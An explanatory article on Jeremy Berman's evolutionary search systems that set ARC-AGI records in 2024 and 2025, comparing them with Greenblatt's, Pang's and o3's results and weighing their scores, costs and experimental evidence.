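# Jeremy Berman's evolutionary program search and his ARC-AGI records, 2024–2025

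## ARC-AGI puzzles and program search before December 2024

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. Most of the puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this without practice, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, did badly at it for years. Jeremy Berman, co-founder of the software start-up Params, set records on the test in December 2024 and September 2025 by building a search around a commercial language model. The model generated many candidate rules, the system scored them on the puzzle's examples, and the model tried to improve the best ones. Berman built on a system that another engineer, Ryan Greenblatt, published in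 June 2024, and on an older idea from evolutionary computation.

### The puzzles

Here is a simple puzzle. The first example pair has an input grid of three rows and three columns, all black except for a red cell in the top left corner. In the output, the red cell is in the bottom left corner. In the second pair, a blue cell moves from the centre of the grid to the middle of the bottom row. The test input has a green cell in the top right corner and a yellow one in the middle of the left column. The hidden rule is that coloured cells drop to the bottom of their column, so the correct output has green at the bottom right, yellow at the bottom left and black everywhere else.

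The solver must choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and an answer with any mistake scores zero. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and puzzles have a median of three example pairs, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, the report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The solver gets two attempts at each test grid. The original rules allowed three, which matters for one of the scores below.

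The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve it at any fixed task, such as a board game, with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from little experience. In ARC-AGI, the experience is a puzzle's handful of example pairs and the skill is its rule, so the learning happens within a single puzzle, as *PotARCin* (2026) explains. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, which small children already have: objects, counting, symmetry, inside and outside. He acknowledged that the test might have shortcuts.

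The winner of the first public ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. The organisers later found that the year's entries together had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by the same kind of search. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the success of search partly to the fact that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning.

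ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but has more complex rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes puzzles in which several rules interact, or in which each step depends on the result of the one before. In others, the context determines how a rule applies. For example, shapes stack up on the left or the right of the grid depending on the colour of their outline. Each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public. People took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next test in the series, gives rougher figures of 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 one. The increase in difficulty was far larger for models. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, though newer models beat ARC-AGI-2 in 2026.

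### Which puzzles a score refers to

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 easy training puzzles and three harder evaluation sets. The public set has 400 puzzles that anyone can download. The semi-private set has 100 unpublished puzzles, which the organisers use to test systems that call a commercial model over the internet. They call it semi-private because each test sends the puzzles to an outside company. The private set has another 100 puzzles, used only for the offline contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in each of its semi-private and private sets.

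ARC-AGI scores depend on which set of puzzles is used. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the contests, re-tested the 2020 winner in June 2024 and got 39% on the public evaluation set but 17% on the semi-private set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted directly, scored 21% on the public set and 14% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize could not say exactly why the scores differed. The public puzzles and their solutions are on GitHub, so they end up in language models' training data, and developers tune their systems on them. The public puzzles may also be easier, since nobody had matched the sets for difficulty. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 did match its sets, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. Scores also vary by chance, and a score near 50% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of five percentage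 points.

Berman's first record was on ARC-AGI-Pub, a leaderboard that ARC Prize opened in June 2024 for systems that use the internet and commercial models. Berman writes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* that the rules allowed 12 hours of running time in a Kaggle notebook and $10,000 of model calls to complete 500 puzzles, or $20 a puzzle. Entrants in the offline contest had about $10 of computing in total. Of the 500 puzzles, 400 were the public evaluation puzzles and 100 were semi-private, though Berman mistakenly writes that 400 are not on the internet. The leaderboard at first ranked entries by their public score and used the semi-private set as a check. By December 2024 the semi-private score had become the main one, and ARC Prize treated an entry as overfitted if its two scores differed by more than ten points.

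### Predicting a grid or writing a program

A language model can try to solve a puzzle in two ways. In transduction, it reads the example pairs and the test input and writes out the answer grid directly. In induction, or program synthesis, it writes a program that turns input grids into output grids, and a computer runs that program on the test input.

A solver can test a program on the example pairs before submitting an answer. Suppose a model writes a program for the falling-cells puzzle that moves every coloured cell down two rows. The program gives the right output for the first example, but on the second it pushes the blue cell off the grid and gets one cell of nine wrong. This shows that the program is wrong and gives a good idea of where. A predicted answer grid can't be tested this way, because it can only be compared with the hidden answer. One could hide an example pair and ask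 the model to predict its output, but success would be evidence about the model in general, not about the next grid it writes.

A program can pass this check and still be wrong. One that moves only the first coloured cell it finds would reproduce both example pairs, since each has just one, but fail on the test input, which has two. With only two or three examples, many wrong programs always fit. Chollet recognised this in 2019, when he sketched a solver that would generate candidate programs, keep those that fit and submit the outputs of the best three. He did not expect the simplest fitting program to be a reliable choice.

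The other difficulty is the number of possible programs. With a hundred grid operations, there are ten billion five-step programs, and each further step multiplies that number by a hundred. Brute-force search is therefore impractical for rules that take many steps. From the test's release in 2019 on, Chollet suggested using a neural network to guide the search towards plausible programs. Language models could do this once they were able to write decent Python.

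### Greenblatt's system, June 2024

Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent about six days on the problem and described the result in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. His system had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, in two stages.

In the first stage the model received the puzzle as images and text. The text gave each cell's colour and spreadsheet-style coordinate, lists of connected shapes and, in some prompts, the differences between input and output. Hand-written examples showed the model how to reason about the rule before writing code. Greenblatt used one set of prompts for puzzles where the grid changes size and another for the rest. The model then produced about 5,000 programs, and the system ran them all on the example pairs.

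In the second stage, the system picked the 12 most promising failed programs, judged mainly by how many cells they got wrong, and showed GPT-4o each program's output beside the correct one. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revised programs. Finally, the system took the programs that reproduced every example pair, ran them on the test input, and submitted the most common outputs.

Greenblatt measured what each part contributed on 100 puzzles drawn at random from the public evaluation set:

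| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts together | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

Sampling more programs helped, but with diminishing returns, as each doubling added about three percentage points. Sampling solved 30% of puzzles with 1,024 programs each, so reaching 50% would take between six and seven doublings, or roughly 100,000 programs per puzzle. Revision reached 50% with 3,040 extra programs by fixing about a fifth of the puzzles that sampling had missed (0.2 × 63% ≈ 13 points). Greenblatt was surprised by how much it helped. This was the most important result in his post for Berman's next work, because it meant that a program written in response to a specific error was worth far more than another fresh guess.

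Greenblatt's 50% allowed three attempts per puzzle; with two, the score was 48%. He had also compared it with an earlier record of 34%, which came from the private set. Commenters pointed out that the system behind that record scored over 50% on public puzzles, and he agreed that he would not have claimed a record had he known. Results on the new semi-private set resolved the question a few days later, according to a comment under *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. In ARC Prize's verification, his system scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private one, well ahead of anything else on the new leaderboard. The score probably fell from 50% because the run was smaller, since he had said he would submit with fewer samples. The similar scores on the two sets are good evidence that GPT-4o was not just remembering published puzzles.

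ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the entry's cost as $40,000, but Greenblatt gave that figure in the comments as his spending on model calls over the whole project, including a good deal of inefficient trial and error. A single scored run had to stay under $10,000.

Asked directly for the answer grid, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set. Chollet and Greenblatt disagreed from the start about how much of the rise to 43% came from the model and how much from the search. Chollet had argued that language models do not really devise new programs for tasks they have never seen. Greenblatt replied that choosing the best of several thousand programs works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right one, since several thousand random Python programs would fail. He concluded that the model must learn something from the example pairs as it reads them. Chollet argued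 that generating programs and testing them by running them is program synthesis, with the model supplying intuition about where to look.

They hardly disagree about the mechanism, and I don't think the 43% settles who deserves the credit. By the end of 2024, the best brute-force entry had reached 40% on the private set without a language model. But some of GPT-4o's failures had little to do with reasoning. It misread larger grids and constantly made off-by-one errors in its code, so a base model that saw and coded better would probably do better with the same search. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues concluded more generally that a score now depends on both the method and its budget. They estimated that a system like Greenblatt's could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle.

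### Evolution with a language model

Genetic algorithms have long used repeated revision of the best candidates. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to a problem and gives each a fitness score. It drops the weak ones (selection) and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest (variation). Then it scores the new population and repeats the process. Variation works poorly when the candidates are computer programs, because a random change to working code nearly always breaks it.

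Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, proposed having a language model make the changes instead. In one test, they planted up to five bugs in a short program and counted how often a single alteration repaired it. Random mutation never fixed all five in 100,000 tries, but a fairly small model trained on programmers' edits to code on GitHub could do it in one step. By January 2024, Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024) had described a general version of such an algorithm in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, with the model carrying out the evolutionary operations through prompts.

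The best-known early success was FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied to open problems in mathematics. FunSearch puts two of the better programs found so far into a prompt, asks the model for an improved one, runs the result and stores it with its score. Separate sub-populations, or islands, evolve side by side so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach, and from time to time copies of the best programs replace the worst islands. After something like a million samples it found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any then known. (A cap set is a collection of points on a grid with three positions along each axis, no three of them in a line.)

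FunSearch's task was easier than an ARC-AGI solver's in one respect, because its score was the size of the cap set, the quantity the mathematicians cared about. In ARC-AGI, the fitness score measures only how well a candidate reproduces the example pairs, while the solver is judged on its answer for a different grid.

In evolutionary terms, Greenblatt had generated a large first population, then done one round of selection and one of variation. He thought more rounds might help but did not get around to running them. Berman used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evolve Python programs over several generations, and in December 2024 his system took the ARC-AGI-Pub record with 53.6%.

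## December 2024: evolving Python programs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Berman's system worked much like Greenblatt's, but it replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed up to three rounds of revision instead of one, and sometimes showed the model several failed programs together. It used at most about 450 programs per puzzle, compared with Greenblatt's 8,000. Berman called the method Evolutionary Test-Time Compute. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training.

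### The prompt and the fitness score

Berman prompted Claude to reason step by step and then write a function that turns input grids into output grids. He took most of the prompt's wording from Greenblatt. He tried many alternatives and found that they made little difference as long as the model reasoned step by step, so he kept a short version to save time and money.

The prompt also included another puzzle with a worked solution. The choice of puzzle mattered more, because a solution that involves vertical movement helps with other puzzles about vertical movement. Berman used the examples that had worked most often in his tests, one for puzzles where the grid keeps its size and another for the rest. Prompts with two or three worked solutions did worse, perhaps because the model lost focus. Each grid appeared in four forms: its dimensions, an image, a text drawing and a Python list of rows.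 This was redundant but gave the best accuracy. Berman had only about $3,000 of credits from Anthropic for experiments, so his tests were small, and he was sure the prompt could be better.

Each candidate program then got a fitness score with two parts, the number of example pairs it reproduced exactly and the number of cells it got right in the remaining pairs. In the falling-cells puzzle, the program that moves every coloured cell down two rows would score one pair, plus eight cells in the other. A program that returns the input unchanged reproduces neither pair but gets seven of nine cells right in each. On a large grid where only a few cells change, this useless program would get nearly every cell right. The cell count is therefore a weak guide, but it helps to rank programs when none has solved a whole pair.

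### Revision and pooling

The highest-scoring candidates became parents. For each parent, the system showed Claude the program and its errors and asked for several corrected versions. It scored these, chose new parents and repeated this until a program reproduced every example pair or the search reached its generation limit.

At the end, the system ran the two fittest programs on the test input and submitted their outputs as its two attempts. Berman required the outputs to differ, since submitting the same grid twice would waste an attempt. The fitness score doesn't distinguish between programs that fit every example pair, which is why Greenblatt had selected the most common outputs.

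Choosing parents purely by score can eliminate the only program that solves a particular example pair. Berman illustrated this with a puzzle that has three pairs. Thirty programs solve pairs 1 and 2, one program solves only pair 3, and none solves all three. If the best ten become parents, all ten come from the thirty, because each of those solves two pairs. Even choosing thirty parents would exclude the program that solves pair 3, since it ranks thirty-first.

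Suppose that grey cells rise to the top of their column while all other colours fall, and that pair 3 is the only pair with grey cells and has no other colours. Thirty programs make everything fall and one makes everything rise. Claude might still find the full rule by revising one of the thirty, because the revision prompt shows what went wrong on pair 3. But it would have to rediscover that grey cells rise, which the discarded program already got right.

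Berman's remedy was pooling, which puts several parents in one prompt. For each example pair, the prompt includes at least one program that solved it, if any did. In the grey-cell puzzle, Claude would see one program that makes cells fall and another that makes them rise, and would only have to work out when to do each.

Pooled prompts are longer, so they cost more, and Berman thought that models attend less closely to long prompts. He reasoned that if a pooled prompt costs twice as much but improves accuracy by only 30%, it may be better to run the cheaper prompt twice. In the end, he ran both kinds of revision side by side. He published no test of pooling on its own, so its contribution to the record is unknown.

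### The submitted configuration

Berman explains the method with simplified numbers, but an appendix to his post gives the version he submitted:

| Stage | Prompts | Programs per prompt | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, shared by both tracks | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Single-parent track, second generation | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Single-parent track, third generation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Single-parent track, fourth generation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
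| Pooled track, second generation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Pooled track, third generation | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 31 | | 450 |

The appendix omits the number of pools, but five per generation gives exactly the 31 prompts that Berman reports. That would make 450 programs in total, so his figure of "up to 500", which ARC Prize repeated, is probably rounded.

The first generation came in two batches, of 50 and then 200, because Claude could solve some easy puzzles within 50 tries, and stopping there saved 200 calls. The calls within a generation ran in parallel, but each generation could start only after the previous one finished. Berman chose the limit of four generations to stay within the contest's limits on time and money.

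Berman's system generated one-eighteenth as many programs as Greenblatt's, but the share that were fresh guesses rather than revisions was only slightly lower, at 56% compared with 63%.

Berman had several ideas for improving the system. It could abandon lines of descent that had stopped improving, and start over if all of them had. It could use several models, since OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often solved particular puzzles more efficiently than Claude. It could also choose a worked solution to suit each puzzle. Finally, he thought that training Claude further on 10,000 varied, correct solutions had a reasonable chance of solving ARC-AGI-1 outright.

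### Do more generations help?

Berman says he arrived at this design by trial and error "(and vibes)", but he ran one larger experiment, on 60 of the easier training puzzles, to test whether several generations worked better than one. Both versions made 200 calls to Claude per puzzle, with the same system prompt and worked examples. The version he called Shallow produced all 200 programs in one generation and solved 42 puzzles. Deep produced 50 in each of four generations and solved 45 puzzles, 19 of them in generations two to four. Berman took this as confirmation that depth helps.

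A gap of three puzzles in one run can't establish that Deep is better. Claude's output varies from run to run, so two runs of Shallow could easily differ by three. The relevant evidence is the puzzles that only one version solved. In an earlier copy of the post, Berman names three that Deep solved and Shallow missed, but he doesn't say how many Shallow solved and Deep missed. Even if there were none, Deep would be the one to solve all three by luck one time in eight if the two versions were equally good. If there were some, luck would be a still better explanation.

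Deep's first 50 programs solved 26 puzzles, and its 150 revised programs solved 19 more. Another 150 fresh programs would have solved some of those 19 too. Shallow used 200 fresh programs and solved 42 puzzles. If its first 50 did about as well as Deep's, the other 150 added about 16.

Greenblatt's 13-point gain from revision is better evidence that revising beats guessing again, but he ran only one round, so it doesn't show whether a second or third is worthwhile. Berman saw a plausible reason for more rounds, since Shallow produced many programs that were wrong by only one or two cells, and revision is good at fixing such errors. But he expected too many rounds to hurt, because with a fixed budget each generation gets fewer attempts and the search stays close to its first parents.

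### The record

ARC Prize verified a score of 53.6% on the 100 semi-private puzzles, nearly four times the 14% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored without the search. The system scored 58.5% on the public evaluation set, according to Chollet and colleagues. The 4.9-point difference between the two scores is within the ten points that ARC Prize allowed.

The score was 10.6 points above Greenblatt's, but Berman changed the model as well as the search. GPT-4o scored only 5% without a search, so a good part of the gain may have come from the model. Some of it may also be chance, since each score has a standard error of about five points. The drop from 8,000 programs to 450 may likewise be due to the model, the search, or both.

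ARC Prize lists the cost as $2,900, or $29 a puzzle, which looks like an estimate. Eric Pang (2025) got the same $29 in *arc_agi*, the notes to a later solver that built on Berman's. Pang multiplied 500 calls by 5.8 cents, the cost per puzzle of prompting a similarly priced Claude model directly. Pang thought the result was too low because Berman's prompts were longer, but the system also stopped early on easy puzzles, which would have reduced the cost. At $29 each, the contest's 500 puzzles would have cost $14,500, over the $10,000 limit Berman says he kept to, so the real average was probably $20 or less.

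At about the same time, a joint entry from researchers at MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% with test-time training, a different kind of test-time compute that adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle. Berman never changed Claude itself, so anything it learned about a puzzle had to be in the prompt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani et al., 2024) describes the joint entry's method. The system hides one example pair and trains the model to predict that pair's output from the others, repeating this for each pair. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids turns a few pairs into as many as 250 practice problems. The adjusted model then predicts the answer for several flipped and rotated versions of the puzzle, and the system chooses the final answer by vote. On 80 public puzzles, this raised a small model's score from 5% to 29%.

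In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, the Cornell team (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of the same design on the same problems, either to write programs or to predict grids directly. The two kinds of model solved different puzzles. Programs were better for exact computation and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction was better for fuzzier visual patterns. This suggests that Berman's system, which only wrote programs, was missing some puzzles that another method could solve. The joint entry beat his on the public set, with 62.8%, according to Chollet and colleagues. But it scored 15 points lower on the semi-private set than on the public one, while Berman's scored five points lower.

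### OpenAI's o3 preview

Berman announced his record on December 6, 2024. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the same semi-private set. o3 was a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. For that score, it used six samples per puzzle, at roughly 55,000 tokens (word fragments) each. With 1,024 samples per puzzle and about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%.

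The cost of these runs depends on the price list used, because OpenAI had not yet priced o3. ARC Prize has revised its figures twice and now lists $26 a puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* gives $200 a puzzle for the smaller run, probably from an earlier version of those figures. By the current figures, the smaller run beat his system by 22 points at about the same cost.

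OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. The rules allowed this, but it makes the result weaker evidence that o3 could adapt to something new. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored 53% at the medium setting, almost the same as Berman's score.

Chollet thought that o3's method was related to Berman's. He said he could only speculate, but suggested that o3 searched among possible chains of reasoning, each a sort of program in ordinary language. A computer can't run such a program on the example pairs, so another model presumably had to judge which chains were good. Chollet warned that the judging model might fail on unfamiliar problems.

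### Berman on deduction and the verifier

Berman had considered the same difficulty in his December post, and concluded that test-time compute alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He distinguished deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, from induction, in which past experience makes a conclusion likely. (This is the philosophical sense of induction; ARC-AGI researchers use the word to mean writing programs.) Language models learn by predicting the next word, he argued, so they can only do induction. When they seem to deduce, they are imitating deductions in their training data. Step-by-step prompting helps because a good imitation of logical reasoning often reaches the right conclusion. As evidence he pointed to Claude's responses in his system, most of which were full of false statements and conclusions that didn't follow.

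Berman saw two ways such models might still lead to AGI. They might become so good at imitating deduction that the difference no longer mattered. His test was whether a model could discover special relativity using only data from before 1905. Or a search through many educated guesses might replace deduction, as in his own system. But a search needs a verifier to tell whether a guess is right. In ARC-AGI, the system can run each program on the example pairs, but there is no similar way to check whether an argument in ordinary language is sound. One could train a model to check arguments, but its judgments would also be guesses, so a good enough verifier "may need to be AGI". Berman thought a new kind of model might be necessary, perhaps one that learns to predict concepts instead of words, though he had not tried to build one.

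The way models learn doesn't imply that they can't deduce. People also learn logic partly from examples, and a model that learns to predict the next line of many correct proofs may acquire a reliable method for deriving it. Claude's errors show that it reasoned unreliably about these puzzles, but they don't show whether models can deduce. Berman had changed his mind about reasoning by September 2025, after training models with reinforcement learning.

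People don't solve these puzzles by deduction alone either. Working out a rule from three example pairs is induction by Berman's own definition. The solver then uses deduction to test the rule on a grid. In Berman's system, Python applied the rules without error, so Claude only had to come up with good guesses at the rule.

His argument about verifiers is stronger, but it depends on how often the model's answers are correct. If half of them are correct, and a judge correctly classifies 70% of both right and wrong answers, then 70% of the answers it approves are correct. If only one answer in a hundred is correct, the same judge approves so many wrong ones that only about 2% of the approved answers are correct. A search through hundreds of mostly wrong programs therefore needs a verifier that rarely passes a wrong one, and running the programs on the example pairs comes close to that. A better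 base model can work with a much less accurate verifier. If Chollet was right about how o3 worked, this may be why it didn't need to run code.

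## September 2025: evolving English instructions with Grok 4

Berman's second system evolved instructions in plain English, which Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's xAI, both wrote and carried out. The evolutionary loop stayed much the same as in 2024. The new system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, which put Berman at the top of both leaderboards.

### Why Berman gave up Python

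Python's great advantage in 2024 was that running a candidate on the example pairs showed exactly what it did. Berman gave this up for English because he found that ARC-AGI-2 rules often depend too much on context to write as clean code. The Python functions grew long and broke easily, while English instructions stayed short. In a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)* (2025), he said that ten bullet points could describe any ARC-AGI puzzle, and five could describe most.

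In one kind of ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, shapes stack up on the left or right of the grid depending on the colour of their outline. That sentence is a fair English description of the rule, but a Python function must also specify what counts as a shape, whether two touching shapes are one or two, and how to tell an outline from a filling. Each definition may work on one example pair and fail on the next. English instructions can omit these details, but they then work only if the reader fills the gaps as the writer meant.

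Berman told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, in *Why ARC Is Still One Of The Hardest Tests for AI*, that by 2025 models had become strong enough to reason about English instructions and check them. The machine-learning newsletter Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, considers the method impossible with any model weaker than Grok 4.

### The loop

Grok 4 first writes 30 instructions for the puzzle. In further calls, it applies each instruction to the input grids of the example pairs, as if each grid were the test. The system compares the results with the correct outputs and gives each instruction a fitness score, calculated much as in 2024.

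If no instruction gets every pair right, the system takes the best five and asks Grok 4 to revise each separately. Each prompt contains the instruction, the grids it led to, the correct grids, and a text drawing that marks the cells where they differ. If there is still no perfect instruction, the system puts the five best so far into one prompt and asks for five new ones that combine what worked. Finally, according to SourcePulse's *arc-lang-public*, a summary of Berman's code, the system uses the strongest instructions to produce several candidate outputs for the test grid.

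A puzzle that goes through every step therefore gets 40 candidates (30 + 5 + 5). Berman counts 36 prompts, which would match one for each of the 30 first instructions, one for each of the five revisions, and one shared by the five pooled candidates. In 2024, by contrast, he counted a single prompt for all 250 programs of the first generation.

Berman found that adding more instructions to a pooled prompt could make the result worse. Each instruction comes with its own attempted grids, so five instructions for a puzzle with three example pairs add 15 grids, or up to 13,500 cells. Reasoning models also generate many tokens before they answer. On many puzzles, more than two instructions pushed Grok 4 past its token limit and the response stalled. Even when everything fit, the model sometimes lost focus. Berman still settled on a pool of five, but he used it only as a last resort.

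Three quarters of the candidates were fresh guesses, up from 56% in 2024. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Berman said that ARC-AGI-2 needed more breadth than depth, partly because reasoning models already revise their solutions before they answer.

A later experiment supports favoring breadth but casts some doubt on the reason for it. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, with its reasoning mode off. Several copies of the model wrote English descriptions of a puzzle's pattern, and another copy turned these into a Python program. This solved 57.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. When Moghe and Chin stopped the model from revising programs after seeing their errors, the score fell by only 0.75 points. Adding more describers was the best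 use of extra money. So revision added little even for a model that wasn't doing long reasoning of its own, though it did have a scratchpad to think in. Errors were more useful as a reason to start again, and a version that could look for a new pattern when its program failed solved 67.25%.

### When a model carries out the rule

A Python interpreter gives the same output every time, but Grok 4 may misread a grid or lose count, so a correct instruction can get a bad score. If the model applies a correct instruction without error nine times in ten, the instruction gets a perfect score on three example pairs only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A search that has found just one correct instruction therefore has a 27% chance of missing it. The revision step can then make the instruction worse, because it asks the model to correct an error that the instruction didn't cause. Berman could have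 run every check twice and averaged the scores, but that would have doubled the cost of checking.

Wrong instructions can also pass. In the falling-cells puzzle, the program that moves every coloured cell down two rows fails because it pushes one off the grid. Given the same rule in English, a model might move that cell down only one row, to the bottom of the grid. The instruction would then get a perfect score, and it would also lead to the right answer on the test grid if the model interpreted it the same way there.

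An English candidate is therefore partly a program and partly a hint to a model that can solve many of the puzzles unaided. A high score shows that Grok 4 produces the right grids when given the text, which is what matters for the final answer, but it is weaker evidence that the text states the rule. SourcePulse describes the scoring as cross-validation, which normally means that the model is given the other example pairs along with the hidden one's input. If Berman's system did this, Grok 4 could sometimes have inferred the rule from those pairs despite a bad instruction.

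Checking the instructions also costs money. For a puzzle with three example pairs, the first 30 instructions take 30 calls to write and 90 to check. The five individual revisions add 20 calls, and the five pooled ones add another 20. Two calls for the test grid bring the total to about 162, of which roughly three quarters are checks. The 2024 system made at most 450 calls because Python did the checking at almost no cost. Berman cut the number of candidates by a factor of eleven, but the number of model calls by a factor of less than three.

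The reported cost looks low for that many calls. Berman's average on ARC-AGI-1 was $8.42 a puzzle, or about seven cents a call even if every search stopped after the first 30 instructions. Asking Grok 4 directly for the answer cost $1.01 a puzzle. Following an instruction may take much less reasoning than solving a puzzle, or the runs may have used fewer calls than the design allowed. Cheaper models could also have handled some of the calls. Berman's code works with models from several companies, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, described the entry as a mixture of models from five of them. Berman mentions only Grok 4 in his account.

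### Scores and costs

Eric Pang, who estimated Berman's 2024 costs, also set a record that month. His system used Grok 4 too, but its candidates were Python programs. The costs for his system and for Grok 4 alone come from Pang's own table, which Kellogg reproduces. ARC Prize verified both ARC-AGI-2 records on the semi-private set.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
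|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% | $2.17 |
| Pang, Python with a program library | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman, English instructions | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | $30.40 |

The ARC Prize leaderboard lists Berman's cost on ARC-AGI-2 as $3,648 for the 120 puzzles, or $30.40 each. Some later accounts attach the $8.42 figure to the ARC-AGI-2 score, which makes the system look less than a third as expensive as it was. Berman gives that figure for ARC-AGI-1. Moghe and Chin do the same, as does *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a later evolutionary solver.

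Berman's search added about 13 points to Grok 4's score on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-2, this nearly doubled the score but cost 14 times as much. Berman said the system was 25 times more efficient than the o3 preview, but by ARC Prize's current figures it was about three times more efficient. His ARC-AGI-1 score was four points above the cheaper run of o3 and eight points below the far more expensive one.

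### Pang's program library

Pang thought that Berman's 2024 system wasted effort because it started from scratch on every puzzle instead of reusing ideas, such as gravity, that it had worked out for earlier ones. He took the idea of a growing library from DreamCoder, a 2020 program that solved sets of tasks and saved useful pieces of its solutions. In *arc_agi*, Pang describes a simpler version that saves whole Python programs.

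For each new puzzle, the system runs every program in the library on the example pairs and scores it much as Berman did in 2024. It then picks two programs at random, favoring higher scores but still giving programs that aren't currently the best a chance to contribute. Grok 4 sees both programs and their errors and writes new ones, the best of which joins the library. Pang built the library by running the system once through 1,000 public training puzzles, which produced 538 programs because some attempts timed out or yielded invalid code.

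On the semi-private puzzles, the system made two passes and wrote five programs per puzzle in each, so it needed only ten calls per puzzle. The second pass can revise the first attempt at a puzzle, because by then the library contains the best program from that attempt.

In tests on 40 training puzzles, Pang found that showing the model a program's errors helped a lot, and he concluded that more context is almost always better. This doesn't necessarily contradict Berman's experience with pooling, because Pang was adding details about the errors rather than more candidates, and his final system showed the model only two programs per prompt.

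His cost of $3.97 a puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 seems to leave out the calls that built the library, since ARC Prize's total of $476 is almost exactly 120 times that figure. At about 40 cents a call, 1,000 more calls would add around $400, and the whole project would still have cost about a quarter as much as Berman's run.

### Was English the decisive change?

Berman changed the model and switched from Python to English at the same time. Grok 4 without search scored 13 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 than his entire 2024 system, half of the improvement from 53.6% to 79.6%. As Trelis points out, earlier systems that wrote Python had not used reasoning models, so their low scores don't show that Python limited them.

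Pang's results are a better test, since he used the same model. If Python were the main obstacle on ARC-AGI-2, his system should have trailed Berman's by much more there than on ARC-AGI-1. It trailed by 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.4 on ARC-AGI-2. The larger gap is about four puzzles out of 120, and each score has a standard error of about four points. Berman also spent nearly eight times as much per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2, which alone could explain a small lead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of method it surveyed, and both systems fit that pattern.

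So English probably wasn't decisive. It may still have helped, because Pang's library could have made up for a weakness of Python, and nobody knows how Berman's loop would have done with Grok 4 writing code. Python programs can score much higher with better models. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system can also use both languages, as Moghe and Chin's did, where English descriptions helped the model find the pattern and Python made it possible to check.

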